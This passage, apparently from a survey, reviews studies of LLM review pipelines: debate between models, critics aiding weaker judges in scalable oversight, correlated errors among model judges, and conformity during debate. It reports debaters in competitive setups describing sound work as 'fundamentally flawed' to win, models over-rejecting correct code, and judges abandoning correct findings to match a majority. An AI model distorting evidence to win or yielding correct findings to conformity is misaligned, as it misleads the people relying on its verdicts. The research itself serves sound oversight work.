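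One result supports debating only contested issues, as the pipeline does. Ji trained a small program to predict which claims should be debated, using the first verdicts, their stated confidence and any disagreement. On WiCE, debating only the 5% most promising claims turned a loss of 1.95 points into a gain of 0.58. Like iMAD, this approach gains mainly by avoiding debates that would do harm.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

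Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, and in three of them debate worked better than letting an answer's author argue unopposed. The critic was free to agree with the answer, so it never had to attack one it judged correct.

The researchers scored the judges by F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, which penalises a judge that accepts everything. The table also shows how many problems each model could solve without help.

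| Problems | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

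The gain from debate depended on how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in the last two rows it was barely better. Being better at solving problems was not enough. In the last row, the debater could solve 13 percentage points more problems than the judge, yet debate brought no gain. In the third row, that gap was under 9 points and debate helped a great deal, though the gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

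The judges also have to check what the critic says. The two pairings without gains met neither condition, but with only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from general ability.

Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers barely changed. If this carries over to contested issues, a good objection should help an adjudicator discard false issues without losing many real ones.

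These gains are relative to a weak judge, and a developer might do as well by asking the critic for its verdict directly. Debate is more useful when there is a reason not to let the critic decide, such as when a person is responsible for the outcome or when a developer trusts an older model more than a new one whose honesty is uncertain.

### Narrowing the dispute

If neither side can concede, a weak judge has to compare two complete arguments that it may not understand. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the judge's task smaller. The method borrows from human mediation and asks two expert models to find the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step on which it depends.

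The process starts when the experts give different answers to the same question. In each turn, they read each other's arguments, identify the crux, reconsider how likely each answer is to be right, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or reach the maximum number of turns. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

The crux of the dispute over the figure in the bridge summary would be which year the sentence describes. An adjudicator can settle that by reading one sentence and one table heading.

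On expert-level science and general knowledge questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with this method and 49.2% with standard debate, in which the experts had to defend their first answers. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 percentage points.

The researchers selected questions on which the experts disagreed and at least one was right, so choosing between their two answers at random would be right half the time. Standard debate did no better than that. The 12.9-point gain is over this very weak baseline, so it doesn't measure the advantage over a single judge.

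Much of the improvement may also have come from the experts rather than the judge. Their discussion can end with both accepting the right answer, both accepting the wrong one, or the two still disagreeing. If the judge accepts any agreement, its own ability matters only when they disagree. Suppose the experts agree on the right answer 45% of the time and on the wrong one 20% of the time. A judge that tosses a coin in the remaining 35% will be right 62.5% of the time overall.

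Jiang and colleagues prove that their method beats debate for sufficiently weak judges, provided the experts' confidence is reasonably accurate. They also assume the experts follow their instructions and reason honestly. The method can fail when the experts agree on a wrong answer, because the judge then hears no objection.

The method fits only some contested issues, because it needs two models that hold different positions, and in most cases the other reviewers never mentioned the issue. In those cases, a pipeline would first have to ask them to check the issue and take a position.

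### Rewarding debaters for useful evidence

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of instructing debaters. The debaters had to decide whether a model's response contained an error, which is close to deciding whether a contested issue is real. The responses included verdicts on factual claims and mathematics problems that the model had invented to meet certain requirements.

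The researchers first calculated how much combining two different models could reduce errors. A judge that chose correctly whenever at least one model was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. They then tested how much of this gain the debates achieved, using six pairs of models and F2, a score that gives recall more weight than precision.

Competitive debates, in which each debater had to defend an assigned side, lowered F2 by 14 to 45 points compared with the stronger model alone on four of the six pairs. Debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour and described sound work with phrases such as "fundamentally flawed". Debates that aimed for consensus usually gave a result close to the average of the two models. That helps when they are equally good, but a strong model paired with a weak one often gave up a correct verdict.

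In the third version, called ColMAD, debaters had to add evidence that the other had missed and accept its correct points. They also listed ways their own claims might be wrong and stated their confidence. A program checked that their quotations matched the source exactly. ColMAD was the only version that beat the stronger single model on average. Chen and colleagues report that it also beat one model answering repeatedly with the same number of tokens, which is the hardest of the three baselines to beat.

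ColMAD changed several things at once, so some of its improvement may come from the quotation check rather than the cooperative instructions. That check would also have helped *Tree-of-Concerns*.

Assigning sides to debaters isn't always harmful, as the gains in MADISSE showed. The risk is probably greater when a judge relies on how convincing a debater sounds instead of checking the source.

A reviewer may also benefit from guidance without taking part in a debate. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that develops research hypotheses, includes a meta-review agent that guides second reviews of promising ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) measured how well the review scores separated correct ideas from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With guidance, this measure rose only from 0.629 to 0.634 on 1,680 ideas about difficult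 science questions, but from 0.521 to 0.597 on 600 ideas from a test about research papers. Since the guided review came second, part of this gain may come from reviewing the idea again.

### What a critic has to add

A critic can improve a verdict only by giving the judge new information about whether the verdict is right. Chen and colleagues express this as a change in the judge's odds. Suppose an adjudicator thinks the complaint about the figure 340 is equally likely to be real or false, and the defender then replies that 340 is correct for a different year. If defenders give this kind of reply to 60% of false complaints and 20% of real ones, the odds that the complaint is real fall from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. If they give it to 60% of both, the odds stay at 1:1.

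A debater whose only goal is to win is of limited use because it may make the same confident statement whether it is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that competitive debate therefore can't guarantee any improvement over a judge working alone. They also derive a ranking in which collaborative debate comes first, consensus second and competition last. However, they define the value of competitive debate by its worst possible outcome and the value of the other two by their best, so part of the ranking follows from the definitions.

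The new information can come from text the judge already has. A judge may have the whole bridge report but miss the table on overdue inspections, and a reviewer who points to that table helps as much as one with access to another document. Critics can also contribute specialist knowledge, the result of running a program, or a search of related papers. Copies of one model given the same text and instructions are less likely to have anything to add, although one copy sometimes notices what another missed.

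Most of the verdict results are consistent with this condition. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at evaluating answers. It did not help the small judges in *SLMJURY*, which already had the correct answers. Ji's panel shared all its evidence, and much of the change was in how strict it was.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims against the work. The two conditions partly conflict, because a judge too weak to find a flaw may also be too weak to verify it. Both are easier to meet when the dispute is reduced to one table, one quotation or one test case. Vague objections about novelty or tone give the judge less to check, and none of the verdict studies shows that debate helps with them.

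Only two of the studies compared here (Havranek and Irsova; Zhou and colleagues) evaluated complete lists of feedback. One found that authors preferred a single pass. The other found that a panel usually led to better revisions, though one judge rated the panel and a single reviewer equally. Both measured how useful the feedback was, not how many of the issues were real. The best evidence on whether issues are real comes from DIAGPaper and *Tree-of-Concerns*, but neither system was tested against a single model that checks each issue once more without a debate, which is the alternative that takes the least compute.

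## Errors that the reviewers share

Suppose Reviewers B and C both claim the bridge summary misdates the report. The report's cover shows the date the inspections ended and the date of publication, and both reviewers have picked the wrong one. The pipeline accepts their false claim without debate because two reviewers support it, and the reviser replaces the correct date.

Agreement between reviewers is evidence only to the extent that they err independently, as the argument for the pipeline assumed. If B and C usually make different mistakes, they are unlikely to have both invented this one. But if any similar model would misread that cover, C's support adds almost no evidence beyond B's.

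### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with a formula from survey sampling. For each judge, write a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. The correlation between two judges' rows of numbers is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* across all pairs, the effective number of judges is

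*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the judges err independently, their mistakes partly cancel out, and the variance of their average error is 1/*k* of a single judge's. Correlated mistakes cancel less, so the variance is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times what it would be with independent judges. The effective number is the size of an independent panel whose average would have the same variance. As more judges join, it approaches 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 here. Groups of five of Kohli's judges had an average effective number of 1.96, and adding the other four judges raised it by only 0.22.

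A high effective number does not guarantee that a majority is right, though, because the average correlation can hide errors shared by only some of the judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, relabelled up to a fifth of a set of comparisons so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong about them. Majority decisions became less reliable, yet the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The shared errors were concentrated in one part of the panel, and the average correlation fell.

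### Nine models against the best one

Kohli's judges came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They answered 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

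| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

The prediction comes from a simulation in which each judge makes its usual kinds of mistakes, but independently of the others. The real panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points below the prediction. The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because a developer needs labelled examples to identify the best member.

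On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore informative, but the judges still all agreed on a wrong answer on 29 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

Hard items could explain some of this, because everyone tends to get them wrong. To test that, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains little. However, the human labels are imperfect. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had no answer that most people supported, so some of the judges' answers to those may be defensible.

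Changing how the votes were combined helped little. Kohli gave more weight to accurate judges, and separately tried a statistical method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on a fourth dataset, which tests preferences between answers, but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. On MNLI, asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

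*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same thing with 15 models answering questions about Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges that checks product labels, made by combining several models with several prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed each of its members. Even a little independent information can help when no single judge is much better than the rest.

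### Better models share more of their errors

Kohli's correlation measures whether two models fail on the same items. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, asked whether models also give the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

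This measure is closer to what the two-reviewer rule depends on, which is whether models that are wrong make the same mistake. Two false complaints become an agreed issue only if they are the same complaint.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

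That multiple is large partly because these models are so rarely wrong. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, and on 4.8% with a correlation of 0.56. The smaller open models in the study were wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of only 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong on 16% of items. Strong judges are still the better choice, and the correlation mainly reduces the benefit of adding a second one.

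The work under review often comes from a language model too. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. A reviewer may likewise miss a flaw in a summary because it would have written the same sentence.

### What shared errors do to the two-reviewer rule

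The earlier worked example assumed that each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of raising a given false alarm and a 50% chance of finding a given flaw. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391 in place of independence, the chance that two given reviewers both raise the same false alarm rises from 0.01 to about 0.045 (0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9).

For three reviewers, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three make the same error, so the calculation needs a fuller model. A common choice is the beta-binomial, in which each possible false alarm has its own probability of misleading a reviewer, and the reviewers decide independently given that probability. With an average probability of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.391, most false alarms mislead almost nobody and a few mislead almost everybody. The model treats real flaws the same way, so some are easy to find and others hard.

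| Event among three reviewers | Independent | Correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two raise a given false alarm | 0.028 | 0.081 |
| At least two find a given flaw | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exactly one finds a given flaw | 0.375 | 0.23 |
| All three miss a given flaw | 0.125 | 0.27 |

With 10 real flaws and 40 possible false alarms, the agreed list now contains 5 real issues and 3.2 false ones, so its precision falls from 82% to 61%. After the same adjudicator rules on the contested issues, the final list has 62% precision and 68% recall, compared with 72% and 80% when the reviewers' errors are independent.

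Agreement is also much weaker evidence when reviewers share errors. In this example, when one reviewer raises an issue, the odds that it is real increase 5-fold (0.5 divided by 0.1). When at least two of three reviewers raise it, the odds increase about 18-fold if their errors are independent, but only about 6-fold if their errors are correlated, which is little better than with one reviewer.

The value of *r* comes from verdicts about pairs of sentences, and reviewers who write lists of issues may share more or fewer errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) allows a rough check, because it had several models list the errors they found in 30 texts. The texts contained 150 planted errors, like those in the earlier study of extra review rounds. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. These counts imply a correlation of about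 0.31. At that value, three reviewers would all miss a flaw with probability 0.24 instead of 0.27. Song's automatic matching may have miscounted some errors, however. The check also covers only real errors, so how often reviewers share false alarms in free-form critiques remains uncertain.

Agreed issues skip the debate, so even a faultless adjudicator would never see the 3.2 false ones, and the precision of the final list could not exceed 69%. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the limit would be 89%.

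Code review provides evidence that models repeat their false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to judge 228 modules of hardware code, half of them buggy. The models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones only 59 times. The false rejections had recurring causes, such as misapplying a rule of the hardware language or adding a requirement that wasn't in the specification. Mahmud also had three of the models judge each module five times. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules, so taking the majority of its five verdicts didn't help.

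Copies of a model may raise different issues in free-form critiques, as they did in *SWR-Bench*, and still make the same mistake when they vote on a particular issue. SummQ uses three copies of GPT-4o, so shared mistakes could affect both its vote on contested issues and its agreed list.

Debate can't recover a flaw that every reviewer missed. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), 11 models reviewed 200 research papers with 717 known issues. Together they found 645 (90%) and missed 72. Only 32 issues were found by all 11 models. The models most often overlooked issues with claims in a paper's prose. Of these 131 issues, 21 were missed by all 11 models. Finding such issues requires noticing that a claim goes beyond what the mathematics supports. A reviewer of the bridge summary must make a similar check to catch an overstated conclusion.

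### Choosing reviewers that differ

Using different models instead of copies of one reduces the shared error, but most of it remains. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models of one family, and 0.47 between models of different families. At these correlations, a panel of three is equivalent to 1.3, 1.5 and 1.5 independent judges. On panels of equally strong leading models, mixing gave almost no gain in accuracy.

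The company that made a model is a poor predictor of which errors it shares with other models. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the full panel was.

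*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a similar surprise. A Gemma model and the larger Qwen model had the most similar errors of any two different models in the study, although the researchers had expected Gemma to share fewer errors with a Qwen model than another Qwen would. Adding a second model helped most when one of the pair was reluctant to reach a verdict and the other was decisive. The researchers tried only six arrangements, so this pattern is worth testing further but isn't yet established.

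Mixing strong and weak models can make their errors more independent, but this helps only if the judges are also reasonably accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority only from 90.0% to 91.5%. Three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%. But on a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel beat those three, 71.3% to 68.0%.

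All of these results concern verdicts, whereas Song's study measured lists. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. This seems to favour diversity more strongly than the verdict results do, but the gap may exist only because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the texts where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The result also came from one of Claude's better runs; across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

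A developer can measure how much the reviewers' errors overlap instead of guessing from brand names. All the reviewers check the same texts with known flaws, and the developer records which flaws each one misses and which false issues it raises. Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable after 200 to 300 labelled items. The developer needs to measure the correlation for false issues separately, because reviewers that rarely miss the same flaws could still raise the same false issues.

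### Checking claims outside the panel

A reviewer can also test a claim instead of asking another model about it. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for defects in security software, compilers and technical standards. Some AI agents proposed candidate defects, others argued that these were real, and a third group tried to refute them. Several of the refuters saw only the claim, so the arguments in its favour couldn't sway them.

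Early in the search, the agents reported a flaw in a widely used encryption library. All ten reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, confirmed it. A fresh session then compiled the library and ran three test cases, and the predicted behaviour didn't occur. The reviewers had all relied on an assumption that is true of ordinary messages but false for the altered ones an attacker would send. Agarwal elsewhere says more than 80 agents were mistaken, but that is the number of agents in the whole search on this library. After this failure, Agarwal required a test before reporting any security flaw.

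Reviewers can also all wrongly reject a real flaw. In another project, they unanimously dismissed one because triggering it seemed to require an impractically large file. Another agent, assigned to search for smaller files with the same effect, found one. The flaw was later listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. The procedure had no step for reviving rejected candidates, so this one was revived only because a person intervened.

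Agarwal's pipeline discarded about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. In two later projects that followed the final version of the procedure, it discarded 25 of 30. Maintainers and standards bodies accepted many of the surviving reports, which is good evidence for their quality. But Agarwal didn't measure how many real flaws the pipeline discarded, and the dismissed flaw shows that it could reject real ones.

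The last stage was a critic from a different model family, and it removed only about five candidates. It reviewed only candidates that had passed every earlier stage, so this number doesn't show how well it would have done as a first reviewer. In one project, it also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved.

One person with relevant expertise ran the whole search, changed the procedure along the way and never removed one safeguard at a time to measure its effect. The study therefore provides clear examples of shared errors but only weak evidence about which safeguard works best. Tests can also fail, as when one of Agarwal's test programs detected a value it had produced itself, which seemed to confirm a flaw that wasn't there.

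In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements, and the models often rejected correct ones. Four kinds of complaint accounted for 87% of the reasons given. The same four dominated for every model, so another panel member would often have made the same kind of complaint. The most common was a claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make it fail.

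Their filter uses the correction that a model proposes when it rejects a program. It runs both the original and the corrected program on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirements. The results decide what happens to the rejection:

| Original program | Proposed correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same way | Accept the program |
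| Passes | Fails | Accept the program |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice |

On average across the five models, the filter removed more than half of the false alarms on all three benchmarks but let through slightly more bugs.

| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected, before and after | Buggy programs accepted, before and after |
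|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

Much of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs pass. A developer who already has such tests hardly needs a model's verdict, and one who doesn't would have to rely on tests that GPT-4o writes. If GPT-4o misreads the requirements in the same way as the reviewer, those tests will confirm the mistake. Jin and Chen didn't report how well the filter works with the generated tests alone.

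The wording of the instructions caused some of the false alarms. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when Jin and Chen asked only for a yes or no, and 73% when they also asked for an explanation and a correction after the verdict. Mahmud found that asking for the explanation before the verdict, along with a step-by-step check of the code, raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Asking for the same check after the verdict didn't help.

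A reviewer can't test a summary by running it like a program, but can compare it with its source. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models as judges of short factual claims, some with a falsified number. Without a source, the majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims. When the same judges rechecked only their split decisions with a reliable source, the rate fell to 20.1%. It could fall no further because they had accepted the remaining false claims unanimously, so those claims were not rechecked. When they rechecked every claim the majority had accepted, again with a source, the rate fell to zero. Because the judges were the same throughout, the improvement came from the evidence.

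The shared error in Zhou and Lin's test was a missed falsehood, but a pipeline that debates only contested issues is also vulnerable to errors the reviewers share. To catch them, it could check each agreed issue against the source. For the false claim about the bridge report's date, that means rereading the cover to determine which date is which. In the worked example with correlated errors, this would add about eight checks to about seven debates.

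The results are weaker when the right evidence is hard to find. For scientific claims, Zhou and Lin also tried a simple keyword search in place of a reliable source. The judges accepted 2.1% of false claims instead of 21.1%, but they also accepted only 32.6% of true ones instead of 59.5%. Sources can also distract judges from errors inside the text. On claims that contradicted themselves, the majority accepted 1.3% of the false ones without a source and 13.8% with a source for every claim. A reviewer who checks the bridge summary only against the report could likewise miss a contradiction between two sentences in the summary.

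## What happens when reviewers read one another

Reviewers B and C both misread the bridge report's cover before any debate began, but a debate can also create a shared error. Suppose Reviewer A correctly says that 340 should be 430, B and C answer that 340 looks fine, and A withdraws the claim. All three reviewers are now wrong, and nobody reading the final votes can tell that A had found the error.

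The two kinds of error look the same in the final answers but have different remedies. Choosing reviewers that differ may reduce the first kind. The second depends on what reviewers are shown and when. To measure it, researchers need a control in which the same models answer again without being shown one another's answers, because a second attempt alone can change an answer.

### Seven judges and three rounds of debate

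Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether each of 600 short programs was correct. Extensive tests determined the right answers. The models first worked alone. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, unnamed, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and then decided again.

Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's response contained no readable verdict, which left 291 programs with a complete record.

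| Round | Unanimous verdicts | 4–3 splits | Individual verdicts changed | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| First debate round | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Second | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Third | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

One round produced nearly all of the agreement, but the majority corrected only two programs. On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 96.3% of the judges' changes in the first round moved towards the majority view they had been shown. One judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew the finding, saying that "the majority of reviewers" had approved the program.

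Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, with at least one reviewer dissenting on 16 and none on the other 8. By the third round, it was wrong on 22, and all 22 errors were unanimous. Shu concludes that debate had erased dissent as a warning signal.

On these programs, though, disagreement was a weak sign of error to begin with. The majority was wrong on 16 of 176 split verdicts (9%) and 8 of 115 unanimous ones (7%). After the third round, it was wrong on 22 of 289 unanimous verdicts (8%). Unanimous verdicts were about as reliable as before, but nearly every verdict was now unanimous, so unanimity no longer helped anyone decide which programs to check.

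Close splits were a better warning of error. In the first round, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs with a 4–3 split and on 85.5% of the other 502. Checking only the 98 close splits, a sixth of all 600 programs, would have caught about a third of the panel's errors.

Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. A single vote can change the outcome only when the split is 4–3. Before the debate, the replacement corrected the outcome for two programs and worsened it for none. After any debate round, it changed nothing. Two programs are very few, but the same arithmetic applies to any evidence that counts as one vote among many, because one vote can't change the outcome once the others agree.

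### How much of the agreement was conformity

Conformity here means changing an answer to match the group's without a new reason. To measure it, Shu repeated the first debate round with less information. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43.2% | – |
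| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

The random verdicts contained no information about the program, yet 89.5% of the judges' changes went towards whichever random majority they saw. That looks like plain conformity. (On a slightly larger set of 303 programs, random verdicts reproduced a similar share of the increase, 67.9%.)

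Judges who were asked to look again without seeing anyone else's verdict still produced four fifths of the increase, so conformity may not explain most of it. The share of verdicts that changed was similar in every version, between 10.4% and 11.8%. It seems that a second look makes some judges change their minds, and that seeing other verdicts influences which way they change.

Some of this switching may be harmless. Many dissenting first verdicts were probably slips that a more careful look would correct. The majority was right on about 92% of the programs, so most judges who joined it were probably correcting themselves. Switching does harm on the few programs where the dissenter was right.

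Showing judges one another's reasons raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than showing them verdicts alone (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). The judges saw short excerpts, however, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from a full argument with quoted evidence.

The influence of a displayed answer may depend little on whether a group appears to have given it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small models a wrong answer repeated on six lines, without saying who had given it. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. When the repeated answer was right, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers. A merged list that repeats one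 complaint in three wordings could therefore sway an adjudicator even if all three came from the same reviewer.

### The programs that dropped out

The most serious limit of Shu's study is that it lost many of the harder programs. In the first debate round, 277 of the 600 programs dropped out, including 86 of the 98 with a 4–3 split. The first majority had been right on 70.8% of the lost programs and 92.0% of the others, so the results mostly describe easy cases.

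One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Shu removed it from the panel and found the same jump in agreement, so that model did not cause the jump. But the number of programs with a complete record rose only from 291 to 298, so the disputed programs were still missing.

A pipeline that debates only contested issues would deal mainly with cases like the missing ones. Ten of the 12 close splits that survived the first debate round moved to a margin of at least 6–1. The majority's verdict improved on two of the 12 and got worse on none, which is mildly encouraging, but 12 programs are too few to settle the question.

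A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems had similar results. In one round, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

### Other evidence that errors spread

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control. Three copies of a small model either debated or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. The study used three models and 2,400 questions, some with no single right answer.

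Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the first vote by 1.2 points for two of the models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. But debate also led to more unanimous wrong answers in all three models than when the copies reconsidered alone. The rate rose from 6.6% to 9.8% for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 points for Gemma. When the first majority was wrong, all three copies gave that wrong answer after debate 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama when the copies had no contact.

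In Batra and colleagues' experiment, the second look accounted for much less of the agreement. Of the questions on which the copies first disagreed, about 36% were unanimous after twelve rounds in which each copy worked alone, compared with 94% to 99% after twelve rounds of debate. In Shu's experiment, a single second look increased the number of unanimous verdicts by a net 113, or 71% of the 159 that had been split. One likely reason for the difference is that Batra and colleagues used a setting that makes answers vary randomly, while Shu used one that keeps them nearly fixed. The tasks and instructions also differed, so neither figure is safe to apply to another pipeline.

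A model may also decide to change its answer before it writes its reasons. Batra and colleagues made models choose right after reading the other answers, before writing anything. In debate, 65.4% of Qwen's changed answers were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. The others' reasoning still influenced Qwen's choice more than their bare answers did. An argument can therefore sway a reviewer before the reviewer has worked through it, and the explanation given for a changed vote is poor evidence that the reviewer checked the source.

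Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, sorted 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the models reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up but the final selection missed it. In the remaining 18, a correct model gave way to the group, or the discussion degenerated into repetition or formatting problems.

These figures don't show that discussion caused 65% of the failures, because the researchers had no matching sample without discussion and some models may have shared the wrong assumption from the start. They also examined only failures, mostly by small models, so they couldn't measure how often debate helped. The 17 missed answers are perhaps more useful to a designer, because a better adjudicator could have recovered them from the record.

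A two-model arrangement can have related problems. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup in which a judge compared two answers, a critic responded, and the judge decided again. It measured how often the verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the answers. When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles, swapping the order left 82% of its verdicts unchanged before the debate and 72% after one round, and the figure didn't really recover in later rounds. Verdicts became less stable in every pairing of judge and critic.

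The researchers interpret this as amplified bias. But they had encouraged the critic to disagree, and a judge that changes its verdict more often for any reason will look less consistent. They also didn't measure accuracy. The more useful result may be the comparison with a separate model that read several independent judgments before writing its own. Its verdicts were about as stable as a single judge's, and they became less sensitive to the order of the answers as it read more judgments.

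### When a minority can win

If discussion only ever strengthened the majority, a lone reviewer would have no chance. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can grow. Their model has three rates:

- *c* is how often a model that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
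- *a* is how often such a model then adopts that answer in private too.
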